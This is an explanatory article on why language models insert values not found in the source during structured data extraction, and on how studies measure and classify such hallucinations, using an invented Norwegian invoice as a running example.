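# Why language models write field values that are not in the document, and what grounding and constrained decoding do about it

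## How a language model extracts fields, and what counts as leaving the source

Structured data extraction means filling in a fixed list of fields from a document so that a computer can store and sort the information. For example, an accounts department may need the supplier, date and total from every invoice, and a car parts maker may need the component and defect from every recall notice. People began using large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, for this work around 2023. The models now do much of it, but they sometimes write values that are not in the document.

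The user gives the model a document and a schema, which names the fields and sets a data type for each, usually with a description in ordinary language. The model returns a record with a value for each field, most often in JSON, a plain-text format of names and values. Some test sets use a separate question for each field, while Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIKIE-BENCH*, give the model the whole schema and collect the whole record in one run. If the document gives no value for a field, the model should return null, JSON's mark for an empty field, which *Structured Data Extraction from Real Estate Documents* (2026) describes as standard practice. A model can return every field with the right data type and still get the contents wrong, as Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI*.

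An invented invoice makes the possible errors easier to see:

```
Halden Marin AS
Invoice no. 7300418826015594
Invoice date: 14 March 2026
Due date: 13 April 2026
Hull inspection, net: NOK 18,400.00
Total incl. 25% VAT: NOK 23,000.00
```

The customer's schema has six fields: supplier name, invoice number, invoice date (as YYYY-MM-DD), total, purchase-order number, and the supplier's country as printed on the invoice. The invoice has no purchase-order number or country, so both fields should be null. "Marin" looks like a misspelling of "Marine", but it is the supplier's name, so the record must keep it.

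### Labelling the source or writing the answer

Before language models became the usual tool, most extractors worked by labelling, also called tagging. For each word in the document, a trained model computes the probability of every possible label. *Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme with labels for the beginning, inside and end of a value, for a single-word value, and for everything outside. In the supplier name "Halden Marin AS", the three words would get "begin supplier", "inside supplier" and "end supplier", while the word "Invoice" would get "outside". The program then copies out the words labelled as part of a value.

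The model's only choice is between labels, so it has no way to produce a word that the source lacks. It can label the wrong words, cut a name short or miss it altogether. It cannot turn Halden Marin into Halden Marine. (Systems in which a language model outputs positions in the text keep this guarantee.)

In generative extraction, the model writes the values itself and can in principle write anything. Rombach and Fettke reviewed 130 extractors in *Deep Learning based Key Information Extraction from Business Documents* (2024) and counted 23 generative ones, which can "output arbitrary texts". All 11 systems built on large language models were generative.

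People accept the risk mainly because a labelling model takes a lot of work to set up. Its final layer is built for one set of labels, so a new task requires a new layer and new training. The median system in Rombach and Fettke's review used 2,172 documents for training and testing combined. With a generative model, adding a field takes one more line in the schema. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) reports that generative models with no training on the task beat classical machine learning and handled unfamiliar layouts better.

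Many users also want values in a form that the document does not use. *Kleister* (Stanisławek, Graliński and colleagues, 2021) presents a test set of non-disclosure agreements and charity reports in which the right answer for a contract that reads "NY" is "New York", and a twelve-month term becomes the code P12M. To produce these forms, the paper's pipeline combined a labelling model with programs that found training examples by matching the known answers against the text, normalised the values the model found, and picked a single value from several candidates. A generative model can write the final form directly.

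JSON can also represent nested records, showing which result belongs to which athlete in which event, while labels on individual words cannot. In *ExtractBench* (2026), Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues use sports results nested six levels deep and a 369-field schema for company filings. JSON can express records this complex, but none of the six models they tested returned valid output for the 369-field schema.

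### Generation, one token at a time

A language model does not read the invoice and then fill in a form. It extends a text. Software first splits the prompt (instructions, schema and invoice) into tokens, units that may be whole words, parts of words or short runs of digits. The model takes in the sequence and computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

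p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until a token comes up that marks the end. The probability of a complete answer Y = y₁ … y_m, given a source X and instructions P, is the product of the steps:

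p(Y | X, P) = p(y₁ | X, P) × p(y₂ | X, P, y₁) × … × p(y_m | X, P, y₁, …, y_{m−1})

Suppose the model has written "Halden Mar" and the possible next tokens are "in" (logit 6), "ine" (logit 5) and "ina" (logit 2). Ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 72%, 27% and 1%. Sampling picks a token at random in those proportions, so roughly one run in four would produce "Marine". At T = 0.5, the probabilities of "in" and "ine" are about 88% and 12%. Greedy choice, which users get by setting the temperature to 0, always picks the token with the highest logit, so here it gives the right name, "Marin", every time.

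Greedy decoding would give the wrong name just as reliably if "ine" had the higher logit, because it removes the variation between runs without changing the ranking of the tokens. Ji, Xu and colleagues ran all 15 of their models at temperature 0, and the errors they illustrate include a tax amount of 2.32 extracted as 4.32 and an address that appears nowhere in the document.

The invoice affects this process only as part of the text from which the model computes its logits. Having "Marin" in the prompt raises the score of "in", usually by a lot. But the exponential function is never zero, so every token in the vocabulary keeps some probability whatever the source contains. Ruling a token out requires a rule from outside this process. *Informed Named Entity Recognition Decoding for Generative Language Models* (2023), for example, masks the scores of words that are not in the sentence.

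How often models depart from the source depends heavily on the set-up. Raman, Naim and colleagues (2022), in *Transforming Sequence Tagging Into A Seq2Seq Task*, trained models to repeat a sentence with labels inserted around the relevant words. In some settings, the models added, changed or dropped words in more than half of the examples. When the output used numbered markers in place of the words, the rate fell below 0.15%.

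Generation did much better in a later comparison. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, to mark people, places and organisations in news sentences. None of its errors was a name absent from the sentence. Its most common error was giving a name the wrong type (38.2% of errors), while the non-generative system it was compared with most often missed names (45.5% of its errors, against 13.7% for Llama). So a generative model can learn to output only names that are in the text. But this one trained on about 14,000 sentences of the same kind and had to repeat only one sentence at a time, advantages that someone applying a new schema to a long contract doesn't have.

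### The kinds of departure

A departure from the source is an output value that the source neither contains nor supports. The invoice gives room for several.

| Field | Right value | Wrong output | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | 7300418826015594 | 7300418862015594 | Altered copy |
| Supplier name | Halden Marin AS | Halden Marine AS | Altered copy |
| Purchase-order number | null | PO-48213 | Filled absent field |
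| Supplier country, as printed | null | Norway | Value from stored knowledge |
| Total | 23000.00 | 18400.00 | Misplaced value |

An altered copy occurs when the model draws on the right place in the document but changes the value as it writes it. *Problem Solved?* (2025), a study of extraction from documents with complex layouts, reports a case in which the date 1992-04-21 was extracted as 1992-04-24. The change can be as small as a lost symbol. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025) has an error class for cases like "~1.45 eV" extracted without its "~", which makes an approximate measurement look exact.

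For a scanned document, whether a value matches the source depends on whether "the source" means the page or the text extracted from it. Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns an image into text, makes its own mistakes. *Problem Solved?* gives the example of "Jim Slattery" read as "Jim Slatters". A language model that then writes "Slatters" has copied its input exactly, but the value is still wrong when compared with the page.

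A filled absent field is one that was given a value when the right answer was null. This error arises easily because one schema has to serve many documents, and few documents contain information for every field. Only 36% of the non-disclosure agreements in Stanisławek and colleagues' dataset mention the length of the contract. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) describes models that defaulted to plausible values when the information was missing. Megahed and colleagues give the example of a maintenance report that records that a motor overheated but gives no cause. The cause should be recorded as unknown, however likely a failed cooling system may seem.

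Unlike "PO-48213", "Norway" is probably true. The model learned in training that AS is a Norwegian company form, Halden is a Norwegian town and NOK is the Norwegian currency. But the field asks for the country as printed, and no line of the invoice gives it, so nobody can check the value against the source. The two kinds overlap, since stored knowledge often ends up in absent fields, and the output alone may not show whether the model recalled a value or made it up. Stored knowledge can also compete with instructions. In a test by Zhan and colleagues, the model labelled "Permian" as a place in a sentence about cash prices, although the labelling rules put such derived uses under "miscellaneous". The researchers attribute this to what the model had learned about the Permian region, a reasonable explanation that they did not test separately.

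A misplaced value is text that appears in the source but answers a different field. Ji, Xu and colleagues show a net total entered as the gross amount, the same error as in the table. In *Problem Solved?* a model gave 2016-10-31 as a file date when the correct 2016-10-08 was also available. The materials-science study describes a case where two materials swap their measurements. In a narrow sense these values have not left the source, since every character is on the page, but the source does not support them as answers to those fields. A check that only looks for the string will pass them. Ji, Xu and colleagues ran such a check, counting a value as faithful if they could find it in the document's text, and models with similar faithfulness rates differed substantially in accuracy.

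A field counts as leaving the source if it is not in the document, whether or not it is in the answer key. When a model returns a field that the key lacks, the model may have invented it, or the people who made the key may have left out something that is in the document. For this reason, *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a benchmark on noisy documents, does not treat its scores as hallucination rates.

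### Changes that the schema asks for

Much correct output does not appear in the source either. The schema asks for the invoice date as YYYY-MM-DD, so "14 March 2026" has to become "2026-03-14". If the schema had an expense category with the options "materials", "services" and "travel", the right entry for a hull inspection would be "services", a word that isn't on the invoice. If it had a field for the payment period in days, the model would have to infer 30 days from the dates 14 March and 13 April.

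These are legitimate because the source and the schema together determine the value. A careful clerk with only the invoice and the field descriptions would write the same thing. The source and schema do not support "Halden Marine AS", because no field description asks for corrected spelling. For the country, the right value can depend on how the field is described. If the description read "country of the supplier, inferred if necessary", "Norway" would be a fair answer and null arguably an omission. Many real schemas do not specify whether values may be inferred, and the measures in use treat inferred values differently.

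### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers usually call output that departs from its source hallucination, and they usually divide it into two kinds, a distinction that comes from research on automatic summaries. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, define intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and extrinsic hallucination as output that the source can neither confirm nor refute. Their example is a news text that says regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that dates the approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination, while one that adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the text does not mention, contains an extrinsic one. They note that extrinsic content may be true and can improve a summary by supplying background.

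This fits extraction badly. A true fact from outside the source may improve a summary, but it makes a record worse if the field should have been null. An invented purchase-order number is wrong, not merely unverifiable, because under the schema the correct value for a field missing from the document is null. "Halden Marine AS" fits both types, since it contradicts the supplier's name and adds a word with no basis in the invoice. *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (2020) had already treated the two types as overlapping, and its annotators marked only whether a hallucination was present.

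*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides hallucinations differently, into failures of factuality (conflict with the real world, or claims that nobody can verify) and failures of faithfulness (conflict with the user's instructions or the supplied text, or within the output itself). This division suits extraction better, because extracted values should be faithful to the supplied document. "Norway", for example, is factual but unfaithful under the original field description. The division still does not separate a swapped digit from an invented number.

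Studies of extraction have mostly defined their own error categories, so the meaning of "hallucination" varies between them. Ferguson and colleagues use it for a value given where the correct answer was null, and count a wrongly copied value as an accuracy error. *Problem Solved?* classifies the altered date of 1992 as a hallucination. Ji, Xu and colleagues classify the altered tax amount as a failure of visual perception and reserve "hallucinated" for values with no basis in the document. The same one-digit error is therefore a hallucination in *Problem Solved?* but not in the other two studies.

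## How departures from the source are measured, and how often they occur

A researcher can check an extracted value against the document or against an answer a person has prepared from it. Both methods miss some errors and reject some correct values. The choice of check greatly affects the result. For example, one team judged the same medical notes in two ways and got hallucination rates of 35% and 9%.

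### Searching the document for the value

The simplest check is an exact substring test. A value passes if it appears character for character in the document. The test takes almost no compute and needs no answers prepared in advance. On the invoice, it would catch the swapped digits in the invoice number, the extra "e" in "Halden Marine AS", the invented purchase-order number and "Norway".

An exact string search of the invoice would miss the net amount entered as the total, because 18,400.00 is on the invoice. It would also miss the wrong date "4 March 2026", which is part of "14 March 2026", and a made-up purchase-order number, 8826, because those digits occur within the invoice number. But it would reject the correct date, 2026-03-14, because the invoice has the month in words, and the correct total, 23000.00, because the invoice has a comma in that number.

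A substring test, which checks whether an extracted value appears in the source, misses some errors. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, show a model extracting "us" as a location from a sentence about a company selling "its stake in us", and "sex" as a person's sex from a message about a sex education seminar. The test would pass both values because both strings are in the text. It would catch the same model's error on an insurance claim phoned in by a shopkeeper, where the model gave the insured object the ID OBJ-000001, which the caller never mentioned.

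A checker can first convert both texts to lower case and treat any run of spaces or line breaks as a single space. "HALDEN MARIN AS" then passes, and so does a name that breaks across two lines. The reformatted date still fails and the misplaced total still passes. Ignoring capitalization also hides some errors. *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data* (Grothey, Odenkirchen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model writing "pN1" instead of "Pn1" when extracting from pathology reports. "pN1" is a code for cancer in the lymph nodes and "Pn1" is a code for cancer growing along nerves, but both become "pn1" in lower case.

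A character alignment score tolerates small differences. A program finds the stretch of the document most like the value, lines the two up character by character, leaves gaps where one has a character that the other lacks, and calculates:

score = matching characters / length of the alignment

Suppose the schema also asked for the charge as printed, "Hull inspection, net: NOK 18,400.00", which has 35 characters. If the model leaves out "NOK" and the space after it, 31 characters match and the score is 31/35, or 0.886. If the model instead gives the amount as "NOK 97,650.00", four digits differ and the score is again 31/35. No cut-off can accept the fairly harmless omission and reject the wrong amount. "Halden Marine AS" scores higher than either, at 15/16 or 0.94, while the correct 2026-03-14 scores only about 0.2 against "14 March 2026".

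### Asking a model whether the document supports the value

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text supports another, called the entailment score. To check an extracted value, a program turns the field and value into a sentence, such as "The invoice date is 2026-03-14", and the model scores how likely the invoice is to support it. A good model should give the reformatted date a high score and "The total including VAT is NOK 18,400.00" a low one, whereas a text search gets both wrong.

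The check might well accept "The supplier's country is Norway" when the document doesn't print "Norway", even though the field asks for the country as printed. It might also reject a correct payment period of 30 days because confirming it requires subtraction.

Researchers also use an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model given written instructions, to find unsupported claims. The measured rate depends on how strict the instructions are. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, had a model write clinical notes from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. They first told a judge to flag every claim the conversation did not state explicitly, and it flagged 35.2%. They then told it to accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names and reasonable medical inferences, and gave it medical reference material to consult. The rate fell to 9.1%, close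 to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

Vachhani and colleagues argue that the strict measure penalises sound clinical work. In one conversation, the patient takes Zestril and the note lists lisinopril, the same drug under its generic name. The patient has pain "after I eat" and the note calls it postprandial. The note also includes peptic ulcer disease, which the doctor never names, but the patient has the symptoms, takes ibuprofen daily and has a family history of ulcers, and the doctor orders a test for the bacterium that causes them. The strict judge flagged all three entries. Vachhani and colleagues warn that training a model to satisfy such a judge could produce notes that are faithful to the conversation but medically incomplete.

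The argument also holds for field extraction in the cases of the drug name and the pain, since these changes are like writing a date in another format. The inferences are harder to accept. The lenient judge passed "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist" because guidelines recommend it, though the doctor had not mentioned a referral. In a record with a field for referrals the doctor made, that would fill a field for which the source has no value.

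The similar averages also do not show that the lenient judge and the human annotators flagged the same claims. The sample note in the paper gives the patient's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years, equivalent to a pack a day for 15 years. The conversation includes neither his age nor how many cigarettes he smoked, only that he smoked for about 15 years. The paper's claim-by-claim comparison for this conversation omits both the age and the pack-year figure.

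### Marking the unsupported words

When a judge passes or fails a whole answer, a reviewer still has to find the mistake. In *Beyond Document Grounding* (July 2026), Kovács, He and colleagues published a benchmark for models that mark the exact characters the source does not support. They started from correct answers about software code, program output, research papers and other documents. A language model then proposed small changes, such as a different value or an invented function name, and a program made the substitutions, so the position of every wrong character is known. The benchmark has 74,285 new examples.

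Character-level F1 measures how well the characters a detector marks overlap with the wrong ones. Precision (p) is the share of marked characters that are wrong, recall (r) is the share of wrong characters that the detector marked, and F1 = 2pr/(p + r). If the error is the word "Marine" and the detector marks all 16 characters of "Halden Marine AS", then p = 6/16, r = 1 and F1 = 0.55.

A small model that Kovács and colleagues trained for the task scored 0.689 on the full test set. On code, it scored 0.60, while the best general-purpose judge scored 0.22. On an older set of document-based answers, the trained model scored 0.818 at the easier task of deciding whether an answer contained any error.

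These scores measure how well the detectors work, not how often models make mistakes, because the researchers deliberately put errors into half of the examples. They also discarded any invented name that already occurred in the source material. This keeps the labels accurate, but it excludes errors in which a name from the source appears in the wrong place.

### Comparing with a reference answer

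Studies of extraction usually compare the output with a reference answer, also called the gold standard or ground truth. Field accuracy is the fraction of fields that match the reference. A model that made all five errors in the invoice table would get only the date right, for an accuracy of 1/6, or 17%.

Comparing the output with a reference answer misses an error if the person who prepared the reference made it too, for example by entering "Norway" as the country. It wrongly flags "Halden Marin AS" if the reference has the name in capitals and the comparison is exact. It also doesn't show whether a wrong value came from another line of the document or appears nowhere in it. The labels on such scores can mislead. The Structured Output Benchmark, for example, has a "faithfulness" score that compares the output with a reference answer, not with the source.

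Different fields need different rules for what counts as a match. ExtractBench (Ferguson and colleagues, released in February 2026) puts a rule for each field in the schema. Identifiers must match exactly. Amounts may be off by 0.1%, a language model judges free text, and a typo-tolerant rule accepts strings with a similarity of at least 0.8. On the invoice, the exact rule would reject the swapped digits in the invoice number, but the rule for amounts would accept a total of 23,020.00, and the typo-tolerant rule would accept "Halden Marine AS".

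The benchmark has 35 PDFs with 12,867 reference values, which took annotators almost 68 hours to prepare. The documents are company filings, credit agreements, research papers, CVs and sports results. The scoring distinguishes between a field that is missing from the output and one that contains null, and counts omissions separately from hallucinations (values given where the reference has null).

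Six leading models of the time made 210 attempts and returned valid JSON in 107. Only 4.6% of the field checks passed, largely because a record that a computer cannot read fails on every field, and every model failed on the company filings, which account for 84% of the checks. Invented values explain little of the low pass rate. Without the filings, 28.0% of the checks passed. Within the valid records, 72.9% passed, though Ferguson and colleagues caution that these records came mostly from the easier documents.

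The remaining 27.1% is not a hallucination rate either, because it includes other kinds of errors. Sports results often failed because the nested list of athletes had the wrong structure, even when most of the individual values were right. The scoring separates omissions from hallucinations, but the published results combine them in a single pass rate.

Accuracy per field can also look much better than accuracy per record. Goh and Mueller tested GPT-5 on messages containing personal information, with a schema of 56 fields. It got 97.9% of the fields right, but only 46% of the records were entirely correct. If the errors were spread at random, about 30% of the records would be entirely correct, so the errors tend to cluster in the same records. Most of the fields are empty in any one message. Goh and Mueller's printed example, a receipt for a course fee, has values for only four of the 56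 fields, so a model that returned only nulls would score 93% on it.

### Errors in the reference answers

Goh and Mueller, of the software company Cleanlab, found that many apparent model errors on public datasets were errors in the reference answers. They report a substantial number of wrong or inconsistent reference answers in every public dataset of this kind they reviewed, but do not give a rate. In one dataset, the reference gives an examination date, 18/01/1960, as a date of birth. In another, it gives a sentence about the French Commercial Code as the end date of a lease. A third labels "assets" as a financial entity in one sentence about an acquisition but not in a nearly identical one.

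Hospital reference data also contains errors. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026), an expert checked the entries that staff had made for ten patients in a research registry, and about 7.5% needed correcting. When a model gets only a few per cent of fields wrong, a reference with this error rate can contain more errors than the model's output.

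Goh and Mueller cleaned up two public datasets and wrote two new ones. They also developed a way to estimate which values are wrong without any reference, by having a second model check the first. The checking model receives the document, the schema and the output in five separate calls. Some calls ask for a score from 0 to 1 for the whole record, some ask for a score for every field, and some ask for a list of suspect fields followed by an overall score. The score for each field is the average of its results. To turn n field scores into a score for the record, the method uses the harmonic mean:

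S = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

The harmonic mean gives low scores extra weight. If five fields on an invoice score 0.95 and the sixth scores 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.80 but the harmonic mean is 0.24, which is more useful when one wrong field makes the whole record unusable. The method then averages the harmonic mean with the other whole-record scores.

On all four datasets, and for output from five models, these trust scores ranked wrong records below correct ones more reliably than either a single LLM judge or the extracting model's own token probabilities. The values "us", "sex" and OBJ-000001 received scores of 0.19, 0.05 and 0.25. But a low score marks any suspected error, including a missed value or a wrong format, so the scores help a reviewer decide what to check first but do not count departures from the source.

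### Counting filled absent fields

The most direct measure of invention uses only the fields that should be empty:

fill rate = absent fields that the model filled / all absent fields

A model that returned "PO-48213" and "Norway" for the invoice's two absent fields would have a fill rate of 100%. Fill rate does not count altered copies or misplaced values in the other four fields. It also wrongly counts a correct value if the person who prepared the reference overlooked it.

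Grothey and colleagues asked models for 11 details of a prostate cancer, such as its stage and grade, from ten pathology reports that described no cancer. The only right answer was "Not mentioned", so any other value was a hallucination. This design makes hallucinations easy to identify, but a report with no cancer may be easier for models than a cancer report that lacks a single detail.

Many studies report the absent fields that a model filled as a share of all fields instead of a share of absent fields, which produces a much lower number. Nachbar and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to fill in up to 61 fields per patient from German notes on prostate cancer treatment. In the test set of ten patients, the model supplied a value where the expert-corrected reference had none in 5.5% of all fields. Only 10.3% of the fields had no value in the reference, so the model filled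 53% of the absent fields. The paper does not report this rate, but it follows from the paper's figures.

Their larger development set, in which nobody had checked every entry, shows how a fill rate can overstate a model's errors. For 24 patients, the model gave a date for a baseline score of general fitness where the registry had none. The researchers found a date in the notes for 23 of these patients, which staff had not entered in the registry. The model's date was correct for 14 patients, so counting every value it gave for a blank registry field as a hallucination would have mislabelled 14 correct values.

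### Invented values in clinical studies and evidence reviews

Medicine has some of the best evidence on invented values, because hospitals and research reviewers already pay people to extract data by hand. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, tested MedGemma, Google's open medical model, on the records of 38 patients, who had a median of 279 notes each. The model gave a value where the reference had none in 13 of 1,063 cases, or 1.2%. Those cases include every possible combination of variable and value, not just those absent from the reference. The model's overall accuracy was only 69.3%, so invented values explain few of its errors. More often, it missed information that was in the records.

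In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in evidence reviews, which pool the results of many medical trials. They ran three models from 2024 on 36 studies of sepsis and sorted the errors into missing, incorrect, fabricated and other. Missing and incorrect data made up 91% of the errors.

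In the first session with the basic prompt, each model had 504 items of background information to extract. The reviewers judged two of ChatGPT-4o's answers, one of Claude 3 Sonnet's and 11 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's to be fabricated. Those 11 were 21% of Gemini's errors and 2.2% of its items. The study defined "fabricated" loosely, as "false data considered to be hallucinations by an LLM", so the reviewers had to decide for themselves whether a value was fabricated or incorrect.

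Using two models can reduce the rate. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review of work up to 2026, cites an evaluation in which a single model hallucinated about 2.5% of the time and a pair of models about 0.25%. The pair was 94% accurate when both models agreed, compared with about 80% for a single model. Part of that gain comes from leaving out the values on which the models disagree, which are probably the difficult ones and which somebody still has to settle.

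*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of language models in dementia care and found that only two had measured hallucination. One of the two was an extraction study, in which GPT-4 invented three scores on a memory test and the older LLaMA-2 invented 27. The final analysis included 710 records. The comparison favours GPT-4 because the researchers made the reference by correcting GPT-4's output.

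Studies that report only accuracy can fail to show how many values a model invented. In *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction*, Jain, Annambhotla and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 532 breast cancer reports. They published accuracy, precision, recall and two other scores, but said that measuring hallucination directly was beyond the study's scope. A wrong "positive" in their results could be a misread negative or a result for a test that the report never mentions.

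In *Predicting Pediatric Urological Surgery Duration Through Multimodal Patient-Physician Feature Fusion* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an engineer checked for hallucinations by comparing extracted descriptions with the original notes for 500 patients. The engineer scored anything false or fabricated 0% and gave incomplete answers partial credit. The lowest-scoring of the four fields averaged 93.43%, which could mean about 33 fabricated descriptions, or none and about 66 that were half complete.

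A study may examine unexpected values one by one without counting them in its results. In *Text mining methods for automated data extraction from health technology assessment reports*, a model returned three combinations of medicine and illness that were not in the reference. The researchers traced each one to a passage in the documents, classed all three as misclassifications rather than hallucinations, and left them out of the results table. Under the definitions used for the invoice, these are misplaced values.

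### Comparing the rates

| Source | Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* | about 0.25% (two models), 2.5% (one) | Hallucinated values | Not specified |
| Oami and colleagues, background items | 0.2% to 2.2% | Values that reviewers judged fabricated | All items to extract |
| Adiniaev and colleagues, citing one extraction study | 3 and 27 cases | Invented memory-test scores | 710 records |
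| Neuse and colleagues | 1.2% | Values where the reference has none | All combinations of variable and value |
| Nachbar and colleagues, test set | 5.5% | Values where the reference has none | All fields |
| Vachhani and colleagues | 9.1% or 35.2% | Claims that a lenient or a strict judge flagged | All claims in the notes |
| Oami and colleagues, background items | 2.5% to 21% | Values that reviewers judged fabricated | All errors |
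| Goh and Mueller, GPT-5 | 2.1% to 23% | Wrong fields of any kind | All fields |
| Ferguson and colleagues | 27% | Failed fields of any kind | Fields in valid records |
| Nachbar and colleagues, test set | 53% | Values where the reference has none | Absent fields |

Much of the spread in rates comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what they divided by. Two studies each appear twice in the table with the same invented values, but each study's two rates differ about tenfold because the denominator changes. The rates in the 20s for Goh and Mueller and for Ferguson and colleagues include omissions and format errors, so they cannot be compared with rates of fabrication alone.

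The documents matter as well. When researchers divide by all fields, the result depends on how many fields are absent:

filled absent fields as a share of all fields = share of fields that are absent × fill rate

The overall rate of invention is the share of cases where the value is missing, multiplied by the fill rate, which is how often the model fills in a missing value. For Nachbar and colleagues, this is 10.3% × 53% = 5.5%. In the non-disclosure agreements that Stanisławek and colleagues collected, 64% give no contract length. A model with the same fill rate would invent a length for about a third of all the agreements, only because more values are missing. Fill rates may also vary with the type of document. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated review, describes models that were trained on reports of randomised trials and made up trial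 details when given other kinds of study.

The studies also used different models. Oami and colleagues ran theirs in mid-2024, and the memory-test study compared two models that were already old when the review appeared. Because hardly any of these studies share documents, definitions and denominators, the table cannot show how much newer models have improved. Anyone who wants a rate for a new schema has to measure it on a sample of their own documents, counting absent fields separately.

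## Why copying from the document goes wrong

A language model has no separate command for copying. Even when it uses the right line of the invoice, it outputs the correct digits only if the network gives them higher logits than every other token. Researchers partly understand how models copy, which helps explain why some values come out altered.

### Induction heads

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain several attention heads. At every position in the text, an attention head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then combines information from them in proportion to the weights.

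Some attention heads, called induction heads, learn to continue repetitions. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head puts most of its attention weight on the earlier B and raises B's logit. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. In the first layer, a head at B's position attends to the previous token and stores the information that it was A. In the second, the induction head at the new A matches that stored information and retrieves B.

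Suppose the supplier's name splits into the tokens "Hal", "den", "Mar", "in" and "AS". Once the model has written "Halden Mar", an induction head can match "Mar" to its earlier occurrence on the invoice and raise the probability of "in". At the next step, it can match "in" and raise the probability of "AS".

The original account, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), defines induction heads by their ability to match what came before and copy what followed. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism is more complex in larger models, but they still retrieve tokens by matching repeated sequences. Ordinary models also spread this matching and copying over many heads. On a short random sequence, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models but only 4 in models with a purpose-built copying component, which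 copied better.

### Disabling the heads

To find out whether models depend on such heads, researchers switch them off and see what breaks. The early work used models that are now old. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park in a long, unrelated text and asked for the best thing to do in the city. They gave each head a score:

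retrieval score = tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copied / all tokens of the hidden sentence

An attention head counts as copying a token if its largest weight is on that token in the hidden sentence when the model writes the same token. Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the cut-off for a "retrieval head".

Switching off about 50 of the top retrieval heads brought every model's score on such tests below 50, while switching off random heads did much less harm. With a few retrieval heads off, a model gave part of the answer, such as the sandwich without the park. With more off, it gave a fluent but made-up answer, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. Unaltered models sometimes made up answers too, and when they did, their retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token of the prompt, which carries little information. When an unaltered model gave the wrong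 passage, its retrieval heads were active but attending to the wrong part of the text. In a test closer to field extraction, with questions about recent news articles, Wu and colleagues reported that disabling the heads reduced F1 by 9.2% and 23.1%.

Later studies mostly agree, though the contrast with random heads is not always so sharp. *DeCoRe* (2024) found that disabling random heads also made summaries less faithful, though the effect varied more. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025), long answers became less faithful as more retrieval heads were disabled, and the errors resembled those of the unaltered model. *HeadMem* (2026) disabled 16 such heads in two models. In Qwen2.5, this did more damage than disabling any random set of heads. In Llama, it did more damage than 20 of 23 random sets, and the damage exceeded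 that of every random set only when 64 heads were disabled. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) similarly found that when models had to retrieve the next item from a long list of records, selected heads mattered more than random ones from the same layers, but only when enough of them were disabled.

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out another limit of the retrieval score: it finds only heads that copy word for word, and may miss heads that help a model paraphrase or reason about a passage.

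Together, the experiments are good evidence that models need these heads to copy. They are weaker evidence about what causes a swapped digit in everyday use, because switching off dozens of heads is a much cruder change than whatever happens in a normal run.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Models seem to have a second way to copy. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads, which promote the next token, from concept induction heads, which attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the whole word. They found little overlap between the two groups.

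They then disabled each group in turn. Without the concept heads, models got worse at translating words and giving synonyms but could still copy. Without the token heads, models failed to copy lists of random tokens but could still copy lists of English words. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and moving several phrases. Llama 3 8B turned a Python loop into a shorter, equivalent expression. The results were similar in three of the four models and less clear in the fourth, Pythia.

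An invoice number has no meaning to carry over, so only the token heads could copy it. The model could copy a company name token by token or by meaning, and copying by meaning might produce a more familiar variant. Feucht and colleagues did not test invoices, but their results fit both errors in the invoice example, the swapped digits in the number and the extra letter in the name.

### Rare names, long numbers and likelier spellings

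A common word is often a single token, while a rare name or a long number usually takes several. The split depends on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows "antidisestablishmentarianism" as 4 tokens in one model and 9 in another.

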